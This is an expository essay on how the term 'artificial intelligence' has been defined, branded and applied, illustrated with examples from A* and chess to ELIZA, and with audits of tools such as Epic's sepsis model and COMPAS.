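Suppose a driver at S wants to reach G. One road runs 4 km to A and then 5 km on to G. Another runs 3 km to B, in the wrong direction, and then 12 km to G. An older method by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra always extends the shortest route found so far. It explores B before A, because B is closer to S, and then chooses the 9 km route through A.

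A* adds an estimate of the remaining distance, such as the straight-line distance, to the distance already travelled. If A is 5 km from G in a straight line and B is 10 km, the totals are 4 + 5 = 9 for A and 3 + 10 = 13 for B. A* therefore goes to A, reaches G after 9 km, and never explores the road beyond B. If the estimate is always zero, A* becomes Dijkstra's method.

Mathematically, A* adds only one number to Dijkstra's method, yet AI researchers claimed A* as AI and not Dijkstra's method, which came from someone outside their field. A* later stopped being called AI too. In *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI*, Maggie Appleton paraphrases a conversation in which Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, pointed out that phones use a classical AI algorithm to give directions and that nobody thinks of it as AI any more.

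Chess followed a similar course. The first chess programs could barely finish a game, but they were a central part of AI. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, IBM said on its website for the match that the machine did not use artificial intelligence. The name was unfashionable in 1997, so IBM's statement may have had more to do with marketing than with anyone's idea of intelligence. Phones now run programs that can beat grandmasters, and Haigh observes that people have responded by agreeing that chess doesn't require intelligence.

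AI researchers often complain that people who stop calling a program AI are moving the goalposts, but it can also be a reasonable change of mind. Early enthusiasts hoped that the techniques behind a good chess program would carry over to many other intellectual tasks, and mostly they didn't. Someone who learns this has good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general ability. It's harder to defend taking the name away just because the method has become familiar, since the program hasn't changed.

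Writers usually credit McCarthy with the most famous statement of the AI effect, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", but the attribution is poorly sourced. Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, found that the earliest attribution to McCarthy he could locate was from October 2011, after McCarthy's death (*Quote: As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, 2024). Three well-known books repeat the line, and all three rely on the same 2012 article.

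Larry Tesler's version also changed as it was repeated. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler, in *CV: Adages and Coinages*, says the actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and dates them to about 1970. Tesler's remark was more about human pride than about the name of a field. It described people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence and therefore have to deny intelligence to any machine or animal that matches them.

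Better evidence comes from people writing at the time. In 1971 Michie quoted Bertram Raphael, one of the inventors of A*, as calling AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. McCorduck complained in 1979 that whenever a program played good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. O'Toole's list includes several anonymous jokes from the early 1980s, such as "If it works, it isn't AI". By then the idea that solved problems stop counting as AI was clearly common in the field, whoever said it first.

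The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling tools "AI" once they work well, while still using the name for tools that don't. This conflicts with the view that the name should be kept for reliable systems. Under this usage, a navigation app that nearly always finds the best road has a weaker claim to be called AI than a chatbot that invents court cases.

### How the name came back

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition competition and beat every other program by a wide margin. Investment followed, at first under the name "machine learning". Haigh (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, shows that "machine learning" overtook both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science" in the Ngram data during the 2010s. In a 2021 book, Wooldridge wrote that many machine-learning experts would be surprised and perhaps irritated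 to find their work labelled "AI", but Haigh thinks this was already out of date.

Haigh finds it remarkable that the computer industry, which usually invents new names for old ideas, attached an old name to a new technology. He believes this happened because films and novels had made "artificial intelligence" familiar and exciting, while "large language model" sounds technical. He also points to the founders of companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, who talked about building machines with human-level abilities or better. His explanation is plausible, but he offers it as a conviction and doesn't test it. The old name may also have seemed more apt because the new systems could translate, write and hold a conversation, and making machines use language was one of the aims of the Dartmouth proposal.

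People apply a name more widely when it attracts money and attention. In the 1980s almost any program that automated a complicated process with coded rules could be called an "expert system", and a few months' experience of AI was enough to get a well-paid job. In the 2020s companies in many industries began to promote their AI investments to shareholders. Some of what they describe is ordinary statistics of the kind O'Shaughnessy found under the label. For example, a bank can start describing a logistic regression it has used for decades as AI without changing the model. Critics call this practice AI washing when it misleads people, and it has led to legal action against some companies.

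This expansion is the reverse of the AI effect, and the same technology can go through both. The Pentagon considered automatic transcription AI in the 1970s, IBM did not in the 1980s, and it is called AI again now. Jelinek's group did not consider its method of predicting words from large amounts of text to be AI, but the method is an early relative of today's language models, which are what most people now mean by the term. Those models use very different mathematics and can do far more.

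### A brand or a field?

Haigh concludes from this history that AI is best understood as a brand, and stresses in the lecture slides for *The History of a Brand* that "brand" is not an insult. A brand can outlive the products that first carried it, as Nokia and Netflix did. It can also lose its appeal and regain it. People judge an object by the qualities they associate with its brand, so a small project called AI seems more important because the name is associated with the goal of building a thinking machine.

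Haigh's best evidence is that similar work was or wasn't called AI depending on who did it and who paid for it. A*, speech recognition and theorem proving all fit this well. Later theorem provers were far better than the Logic Theorist, but their makers didn't claim to imitate human thought and didn't call them AI. (Theorem proving is now called AI again, in agents that connect a language model to Lean.) A few institutions also strongly influenced what students learned to call AI. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford.

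No single method unites everything that has been called artificial intelligence. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name in the 1950s. Haigh replies that this describes most current systems, but that the dominant approaches from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics. Bender, too, describes the original name as a wrapper for a diverse set of problems.

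One reply is that a research field can keep its identity while its methods change. Doctors replaced bloodletting with antibiotics, and nobody concludes that "medicine" is only a brand, because the aim was still to treat illness. AI has also had a fairly constant aim, to make machines do things that seem to need intelligence. Haigh concedes much of this. In *AI History Project*, he says that AI had the usual courses, journals, conferences and textbooks from the 1960s to the 1980s, and compares it to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine work of an established discipline. In the slides he adds that all disciplines are brands in a sense, though AI is unusually vague about its methods.

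The comparison with medicine works for the field, but less well for product labels. A common aim explains why SHRDLU and AlexNet can appear in the same textbook, but not why Dijkstra's method, which serves the same aim as A*, stayed outside the field, or why neural-network researchers preferred other names for about two decades for work that the Dartmouth proposal had listed. Software companies can also use the name without joining the field or sharing its aim.

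Haigh's historical argument about the AI brand doesn't depend on his opinion of the technology. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, he wrote that nothing sold as AI had come close to human-like intelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim much harder to defend. But a name can move from one technology to another even if the latest one turns out to be very capable.

People who want "AI" to exclude narrow tools, or to include every statistical model, can't argue that it has always done so. SHRDLU and XCON were narrow tools and among the best-known examples of AI, and for about twenty years many people who built statistical models avoided the name.

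Even though the use of "artificial intelligence" has changed, a boundary may still be useful, and some boundaries may be better than others. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, and astronomers in the early nineteenth century counted Ceres, which they later reclassified as an asteroid. The astronomers who voted on Pluto in 2006 could still define "planet", but they couldn't get the definition from this history. They had to argue for one and check which objects it included.

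## Published definitions applied to six systems

One can check a definition of artificial intelligence, like a definition of "planet", by seeing which candidates it includes. The candidates here are the thermostat, the chess program, the credit score, ELIZA, the research assistant and the proof-finding agent.

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) separates dictionary definitions, which report how people use a word, from working definitions, which propose how to use it. Wang thinks AI has a fairly clear dictionary definition, which is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use that to decide whether a paper is in scope, but it doesn't help a research team decide what to build. Most scholarly definitions are working definitions, so the fact that other people use the word differently does not refute them. They can still be vague or include things their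 proposers would want to exclude.

### Thinking or acting, like people or ideally

*What Is AI?*, the opening section of the standard textbook (Russell and Norvig, 2021), sorts definitions into four types. They differ in whether they concern thought or behaviour, and in whether they compare the machine with people or with an ideal of rationality, loosely described as doing the "right thing".

The Turing test is the best-known way to judge whether a machine acts like a human, but only a very broad system could pass it. Other definitions of this type require only a single task. *Introduction*, the corresponding chapter of an earlier edition, quotes Ray Kurzweil's 1990 phrase about machines that "perform functions that require intelligence when performed by people". Chess qualifies under Kurzweil's wording, and long multiplication probably does too. Bender asks whether people mean that a system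 is AI if it can do something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything people can do.

Russell and Norvig point out that AI researchers have put little effort into passing the Turing test. They compare AI to aeronautics, which succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds. They add that aeronautics textbooks do not set the goal of building machines that can fool pigeons.

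Good results can't establish that a program thinks like a human, because that depends on how the program works. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared the steps and timing of their General Problem Solver, a program from around 1960, with those of people solving the same problems. Minimax would fail this comparison however well it played, because no human player considers every legal reply to every legal move.

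Thinking rationally means drawing correct inferences. For example, if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates must be mortal. Probability theory extends the idea to uncertain information. A program that regularly draws false conclusions from true premises does not meet this definition. The proof-finding agent meets it well, at least for the proofs that Lean accepts. ELIZA does not meet it because it draws no conclusions.

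According to Russell and Norvig, acting rationally has been the dominant approach for most of the field's history. They define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, when there is uncertainty, "the best expected outcome". Under this definition, a rational decision can still turn out badly. Suppose the made-up credit score gives a borrower with two missed payments a 20 percent risk of default, and a repaid loan earns the lender 100 dollars while a default costs 500. Lending to this borrower is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20 dollars on average, so a rational lender refuses. A borrower with no missed payments has a risk of about 5 percent. That loan is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70 dollars on average, so a rational lender agrees, even though about one in twenty such borrowers will default.

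Russell and Norvig call this approach the "standard model" and say that it is not unique to AI. Control engineers design controllers that minimise a cost function, and statisticians choose decision rules that minimise a loss. A thermostat is a simple controller, so it is hard to exclude from the definition. Wood and colleagues object that even a toaster "does the right thing" when it toasts bread properly. That is a fair objection to the short version of the definition, but Russell and Norvig also expect an agent to perceive its environment, keep going for a long time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A basic toaster does almost none of this. A thermostat senses the temperature and runs unattended for years, but a person chooses its goal.

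John McCarthy claimed in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs", as Frasca-Spada recalls in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*. But McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, not as a whole mind, so a machine could presumably have beliefs in this thin sense without being intelligent.

### Scope, foresight and adaptation

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) define "general intelligent action" as "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action": behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of the environment "in any real situation", within some limits of speed and complexity. Supporters of restricted use often quote this definition, which no narrow tool comes close to meeting. Newell and Simon needed the term for a hypothesis about what kind of machine could be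 generally intelligent, not to define artificial intelligence. Others can borrow their standard to restrict the name, but they did not use it that way themselves. In the same lecture, they treat their own research since the 1950s, including the Logic Theorist, as part of the development of AI.

In the preface to a history of AI, Nils Nilsson (2009) defines intelligence as what enables something to "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". He places humans, animals and some machines along a continuum with no sharp breaks, with "smart cameras" near the primitive end. He calls this "a rather generous view" and includes some control engineering and statistics in the history.

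In 2016, a panel of researchers at Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) applied Nilsson's definition to particular machines. The panel's *Defining AI* places thermostats, cruise control and Go programs on a single spectrum. It also includes the pocket calculator, which "almost never makes a mistake", but adds that such simple devices have little in common with today's AI. It lists scale, speed, autonomy and generality as the differences between a calculator and a human brain, but not reliability, on which the calculator would rank higher.

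The panel's approach produces a ranking, but somebody still has to decide where in the ranking AI begins. It also depends on a loose reading of "foresight", since a thermostat reacts only to the present temperature, while minimax does little except look ahead.

Wang's working definition separates intelligent systems from others much more clearly. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that is sure to solve the problem, and resources are insufficient when it doesn't have time to run one. The system must also cope with deadlines and with new tasks of any content. Under these conditions, it has to rely on what it has learned so far.

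For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", not being unable to solve problems. A minimax program with a fixed scoring formula is not intelligent even if it beats everyone, because it would play the same way after a thousand defeats. Wang also requires an intelligent system to accept tasks of any content, which excludes narrow programs that learn, such as Samuel's checkers player. Wang doesn't consider fixed programs inferior. In a stable environment, they are usually simpler and more efficient than intelligent ones.

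Language-model agents are harder to classify under this definition. Developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged while people use it, and Wang complained in 2019 that deep learning had trouble learning from data that arrive piece by piece. But an agent that reads Lean's error message and tries a different proof is using experience, with limited resources, to work on a theorem nobody gave it a procedure for proving. It may lose that experience when the task ends, unless it keeps notes.

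Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer three rough tests in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They ask whether people need training or creative effort to do the task, whether the system's behaviour emerged indirectly, such as by learning from examples, and whether the system has some autonomy and flexibility. The second test is a technique criterion, so it can oddly give different results for identical formulas. If one lender estimated the weights in its scoring formula from past records, and another lender's manager happened to choose the same weights by hand, only the first lender's system would pass.

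### How the six systems come out

| Definition | Thermostat | Minimax chess | Credit score | ELIZA | Research assistant | Proof-finding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one task that takes people intelligence (Kurzweil) | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Can pass for a person (Turing test) | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Thinks like a person | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
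| Draws correct inferences | No | Yes, to a fixed depth | In part | No | Often | Yes, for proofs that pass |
| Acts rationally (Russell and Norvig) | Barely | Yes | Only with a decision rule | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Has the scope of human action (Newell and Simon) | No | No | No | No | No | Disputed for the underlying model |
| Position on the continuum (Nilsson) | Very low | Low | Low | Very low | Much higher | Much higher |
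| Adapts with too little knowledge and time (Wang) | No | No | No | No | In part | In part |
| Passes the three tests (Narayanan and Kapoor) | One at most | One or two | Two | One at most | All three | All three |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. The credit score is one, because the software only produces a number. To get an agent, the bank has to add a rule, such as refusing everyone whose risk is above 17 percent, roughly the break-even point for the loan described above. If a loan officer decides instead, the software takes no action. Definitions that require action or autonomy therefore fit the system at a bank that automates its refusals better than the system at a bank where loan officers use the same score. It would be strange to conclude that only the first bank has AI.

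The thermostat counts as artificial intelligence only under Nilsson's definition and a loose reading of Russell and Norvig's. The Turing test, Newell and Simon's standard and Wang's definition all exclude the four older systems, though Wang's does so mainly because they never change.

ELIZA does worse than the chess program on almost every row, although its users found it far more like a mind. It does much better under the Dartmouth definition, which concerns behaviour that people would call intelligent in a human, at least until the user works out how it operates. The research assistant does well on most rows despite its dead links. The published definitions therefore give little support to someone who thinks that unreliable chatbots shouldn't be called artificial intelligence, and that person will have to add a condition about reliability.

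### Can reliability be part of the definition?

A chess program that loses every game is still a chess program, just as a blunt knife is still a knife. People use such words for what a thing is meant to do, not how well it does it, although a program that mostly made illegal moves would hardly be playing chess. The comparison assumes that "artificial intelligence" names a kind of thing, as "knife" does, rather than praising it, as "sharp" does. The term works like "knife" when it names a research field and its products. In an advertisement it works more like "sharp", which doesn't apply to a blunt knife, so the same chatbot can seem to deserve the name in one context but not the other.

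The share of a tool's alarms that are right also depends on where people use it. Suppose a program for detecting a disease catches 90 percent of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the program flags 450 sick people and 50 healthy ones, so 90 percent of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where only 50 of 1,000 people have it, the program flags 45 sick people and 95 healthy ones, so only 32 percent of its alarms are right. If a definition of AI required at least 80 percent of alarms to be right, the same program would be AI in the clinic but not in the screening programme. The definition could set the threshold for a stated use, but people would then need to know what a program was for before they could say whether it was AI.

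A system could also gain or lose the name with a software update. A research assistant could become AI on the day its developer added a link checker. Such changes suit a roadworthiness certificate, which should change when the car does, but people who write laws or organise a research field need categories that stay the same from one week to the next.

It is also unclear which success rate should count. A proof-finding agent may fail many times before Lean accepts a proof, so its success rate can be very low across attempts but nearly perfect across accepted proofs. A developer can raise a tool's score by making it decline hard questions, and a pocket calculator scores so well partly because it is never given any. People who work on hard problems are often wrong, so a strict reliability condition could exclude a good doctor who sees mostly rare diseases. Wang argues that nobody working with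 insufficient knowledge can guarantee a correct answer.

Critics of bad tools have a practical reason to keep calling them AI. In AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It did no better than a prediction based only on the defendant's age and number of prior offences. Narayanan and Kapoor count COMPAS as AI and say that it does not work and perhaps never will. If a tool had to work to count as AI, this criticism would contradict itself, and a vendor could answer complaints about its AI by saying that the product had never been AI.

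### Intelligence as an achievement

The case for requiring reliability starts from the meaning of "intelligence". Some words imply success, while others imply only an attempt. A doctor can treat a patient who stays ill, but can't have cured that patient. If "intelligent" is like "cured", then a research tool that makes up its sources hasn't done anything intelligent, and calling it "artificial intelligence" gives it undeserved credit.

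Several definitions partly support this. Newell and Simon measure intelligence by a system's ability to achieve stated ends despite difficulties and variations in its task. Frasca-Spada quotes James Albus, who defined intelligence in 1991 as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where appropriate action "increases the probability of success". Wang quotes Marvin Minsky on "the ability to solve hard problems", which nobody would credit to a person who had never solved one.

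All of these definitions describe an ability, though, and people can have an ability and still sometimes fail. A good doctor misdiagnoses some patients. No single success rate can serve as the threshold for every task. A baseball player who gets a hit in three out of ten attempts is very good, while someone who calls half of all coin tosses correctly has no ability. It makes more sense to compare a system with what one could achieve without it, but the result still depends on which alternative is chosen. COMPAS might do better than a coin toss, but it does no better than the rule based on two facts.

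The achievement argument therefore supports only a low minimum standard. A tool that does no better than chance or a trivial rule has a poor claim to be intelligent at its task. The tools that people usually complain about do much better than that. A judge may find a legal research database unacceptable because it invents some of its content, but it still does far better than picking cases at random.

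The minimum standard for "intelligence" applies to "artificial intelligence" only if artificial intelligence has to be actual intelligence. The textbook section *What is Artificial Intelligence?* warns against confusing the difference between natural and artificial with the difference between real and fake. Electric light is artificial but is still real light, while a silk flower only looks like a flower. If artificial intelligence is like electric light, it has to meet the standard. If it is like a silk flower, looking intelligent is enough and reliability doesn't matter. The textbook's warning favours the comparison with electric light.

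Wang nevertheless rejects a test based on results, because adaptation "refers to the attempt, not the consequence". Suppose a spam filter keeps adjusting to the messages it receives, and then spammers change their methods. The adjustments may make the filter worse, but Wang would still call them adaptive, since they made sense given the filter's experience. Russell and Norvig's "best expected outcome" likewise depends on the information available when the system made its choice.

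This seems a better standard than counting errors, because it separates bad luck from bad method. A lender who accepts a 5 percent risk and loses money has been unlucky. A research assistant that has a browser but cites a web address without opening it has used a bad method, because a quick check would have caught the mistake.

Even so, the verdict depends on the goal, because Russell and Norvig define the right thing for a machine to do by the objective people give it. An invented court case can be a very plausible continuation of a legal brief, so a language model that produces one may be doing well at the prediction task its developers set and badly at the task the lawyer had in mind. Russell and Norvig call the problem of making the objective match what people really want the value alignment problem. An invented citation may therefore reflect a badly chosen objective as much as a lack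 of intelligence, and we can't distinguish the two from an error rate.

### What a definition can settle

Wang judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950. A good definition should be similar to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. Defining AI as "whatever works reliably" is simple and might help a hospital choose software. But it departs from ordinary usage by excluding SHRDLU and including calculators, and it isn't exact until someone specifies the task, the setting and the required reliability. Nilsson's definition also fits ordinary usage loosely and isn't exact. Wang's own definition is more exact, but it excludes most products that people now call AI.

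Researchers weigh the four requirements differently, as Wang admits. Analyzing definitions can show what each one commits its supporters to, but not which weights to use. Someone who cites Newell and Simon's standard to deny that a chatbot is AI must also deny that Deep Blue is AI. A company that relies on Nilsson's definition to call its billing software AI has no grounds to object when a competitor sells a thermostat as AI.

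Surveys can directly test only one of the requirements, similarity to ordinary usage. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) surveyed AI researchers in May and July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Participants were recruited mainly through international AI mailing lists and lists at leading universities. In the first survey, 98 researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six technologies and rated on a seven-point scale whether each was based on AI.

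| Technology | What it does | Researchers who agreed at least somewhat that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Answers spoken requests | 93% |
| Automated licence plate reader | Reads number plates from camera images | 80% |
| Booking photo comparison software | Matches faces against police photographs | 74% |
| Roomba | Vacuums floors by itself | 60% |
| Forward-looking infrared camera | Shows heat as an image | 11% |
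| Binoculars | Magnify | 0% |

Most of the researchers were clearly willing to call narrow tools AI. Krafft and colleagues slightly overstate the consensus when they see broad agreement on every system except the Roomba, since about a quarter of the researchers did not agree that face-matching software was AI. Still, the researchers were more willing to use the term than some officials were. An earlier study by three members of the team had found that government employees did not regard licence plate readers or photo comparison software as AI or machine learning.

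When Krafft and colleagues asked researchers to define AI, only 18 wrote a definition. The team sorted the definitions into Russell and Norvig's four types and found that 13 described ideal thinking or behaviour instead of comparing machines with humans. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the two people sorting the definitions agreed at first on only 56 percent of them.

In the second survey, 86 researchers answered the question directly. When they chose among four sample definitions, 65 percent picked one of the two "ideal" examples, and when they chose among the categories themselves, 66 percent picked an ideal type. The samples did not separate the categories very cleanly. The one for ideal thinking was Google's "AI is computer programming that learns and adapts", which someone could choose because they like machine learning, without having any view about rationality.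 The direct question about categories avoids this problem and gave almost the same result.

Krafft and colleagues then examined 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions they found, 57 percent emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62 percent of the policy definitions, compared with 28 percent of the researchers' definitions.

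They worried that definitions based on human likeness would lead lawmakers to focus on hypothetical machines and neglect tools that the police were already using. Part of this worry is out of date, because systems that converse and write like people are now ordinary products. But comparison with humans still works badly for a licence plate reader, which does one thing and doesn't resemble a person.

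The doubts about the Roomba fit a remark in Narayanan and Kapoor's *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, which lists robot vacuum cleaners among the things that people would once have called AI but probably wouldn't today. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are more likely to use the name for technology that is new and unreliable. The 2019 surveys can't test this, because Krafft and colleagues did not ask how well any of the six technologies worked. Still, Siri came first although it often misunderstood its users, and binoculars, which are dependable, scored zero.

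## What tests of working tools show about reliability

Talking to a program is a poor way to find out how well it works. In the first well-documented example, from the 1960s, people credited Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA with an understanding that its simple rules couldn't have given it. Researchers have since tested many tools by comparing their output with what actually happened, or with answers that specialists checked.

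### ELIZA and its users

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's rules in detail because he wanted readers to stop being impressed by it. ELIZA looks for the highest-ranked keyword in the user's sentence. Each keyword has templates that split a sentence into pieces, and each template has several rules for building a reply from those pieces. ELIZA uses these rules in turn so that it doesn't repeat itself too soon.

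Suppose a user types "You never listen to me" to ELIZA. This exchange is made up, but it follows the published rules. The keyword is "you", and one template fits any sentence that contains "you" and later "me". ELIZA keeps the words in between, adds a stock phrase, and prints "What makes you think I never listen to you?" The user then types "My sister forgot my birthday." If the script lists "sister" as a family word, ELIZA can reply "Tell me more about your family." It also stores a copy of the sentence with the pronouns changed. When the user later types something without a keyword, such as "It rained all week", ELIZA may print "Please go on", or it may use the stored sentence and print "Earlier you said your sister forgot your birthday."

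The same rules that make the last reply sound attentive work equally well on nonsense. They turn "You purple me" into "What makes you think I purple you?"

Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Bender adds two stories from Weizenbaum's later book. His secretary asked him to leave the room so he wouldn't see her conversation with the program, and psychologists talked excitedly about using it to give more people access to therapy. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because it produces fluent language is now called the ELIZA effect.

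Weizenbaum thought the psychiatric setting helped the program seem to understand. If someone mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. People using the program make the same assumption, and so supply the knowledge it lacks. Bender argues more generally that people make sense of any text by working out what its author was trying to convey, so they imagine an author even when there isn't one.

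These are anecdotes from one laboratory. Weizenbaum didn't say how many people used ELIZA or how many it fooled, so his report shows that the effect occurs but not how common it is. He wanted experiments in which researchers would make the program worse step by step and record when people stopped believing in it.

Weizenbaum proposed testing whether a program could draw valid conclusions from what people told it, which is a better test of understanding than whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA would fail this test because it discards almost everything the user types. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) adds that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

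Bender applies the ELIZA effect to today's chatbots, which she thinks, like ELIZA, only manipulate the form of language. The effect is a good reason not to trust an answer just because it is well written, but it is not evidence that the answer is wrong. Someone has to check a fluent system's answers to find out whether it is reliable.

### How tools fail

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that even critics of AI often assume a system works, and debate only whether it is fair or whether criminals could misuse it. To show how often this assumption fails, they reviewed a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which technology presented as AI, machine learning or "data-driven" caused the reported harm by failing, and sorted the causes into four groups.

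Some tools are built for impossible tasks. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict criminality from a photograph of a face, although the two have no plausible connection. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the data don't exist. Predicting where crimes will happen would require accurate records of past crimes, but police records show only the crimes that victims reported or officers looked for.

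Engineering failures come from bad decisions during development. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find people who had taken English tests in Britain on behalf of visa applicants. It classed 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The British government began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. Missing safety features are also engineering failures. One smoke detector responded to a wave of the hand, so users could switch it off by accident.

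Some failures appear only when people start using a tool. A language model in Google's search engine mishandled negation, so a search for what to do during a seizure returned a list of things not to do. In Las Vegas, almost half of the police's face-recognition searches in one year used pictures unsuitable for the software. The program would have done better with good photographs, so its error rate depended partly on the officers.

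The remaining group consists of false or misleading claims. The start-up ScaleFactor said its AI could replace accountants for small businesses, but former employees said dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. Amazon sold its face-recognition service, Rekognition, to police departments. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at its default setting, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon answered that police should use a stricter setting, but at least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

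Raji and colleagues write that deployed AI systems "often do not work". Their 283 cases can't establish how often, because the researchers selected cases in which something had gone wrong and had no count of the tools that worked. The cases are much better evidence of the variety of failures. They also show that a low error rate in the laboratory is not enough to ensure that a tool works in practice. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted their taxonomy of failures in its discussion of general-purpose AI and warned that some problems appear only in realistic use.

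Only the false claims have much to do with the name "AI". The label was wrong for ScaleFactor's service under almost any definition, because people were doing the work. The voice-recognition software did use AI techniques, and the objection to it is that the government relied on its results.

### A sepsis alert in hospitals

An audit that follows every case in which people used a tool can measure the tool's error rate, which a collection of failures can't. Hospitals are well suited to such audits because they record what happens to each patient.

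Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a logistic regression model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Three years later, a team at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The team used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the model's scores ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, much worse than the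 company had reported. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

Epic disputed the study, but the two sides had measured slightly different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection, so a high score could come too late to tell them anything new.

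The model's performance varied widely from place to place. Published tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems.

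Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. Hospitals can also adjust the model to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, where both calculated scores for the same patients every 15 minutes. The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site.

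Most of its alarms were still false. Wong and colleagues set the alert at each site so that it caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The alert caught about 25 of them and missed 16. It also flagged about 163 patients who did not develop sepsis, so only 13 percent of the flagged patients had it.

At MetroHealth in Cleveland the figure was 20 percent, even though sepsis was less than half as common there, because the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. A hospital therefore can't predict how reliable its alerts will be from its sepsis rate alone, or from another hospital's results.

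The comparison leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores in such cases. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. Half of the correct alerts at Michigan came at least seven hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, which could be enough time to help, but staff also had to deal with the false alerts.

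The 2021 result is partly out of date, since Epic's newer model is clearly better. Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the newer model in August 2025. However, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

### COMPAS and a rule with two inputs

An audit can also test whether a complicated tool does better than a simple one. COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, is a good candidate for such a test. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it draws on 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail, and gives scores from 1 to 10.

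In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with a logistic regression that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. This amounts to drawing a straight line on a chart of those two numbers and predicting that everyone on one side will reoffend. Their records covered 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed who was arrested again within two years. They fitted the regression to 80 percent of the defendants, tested it on the other 20 percent, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits.

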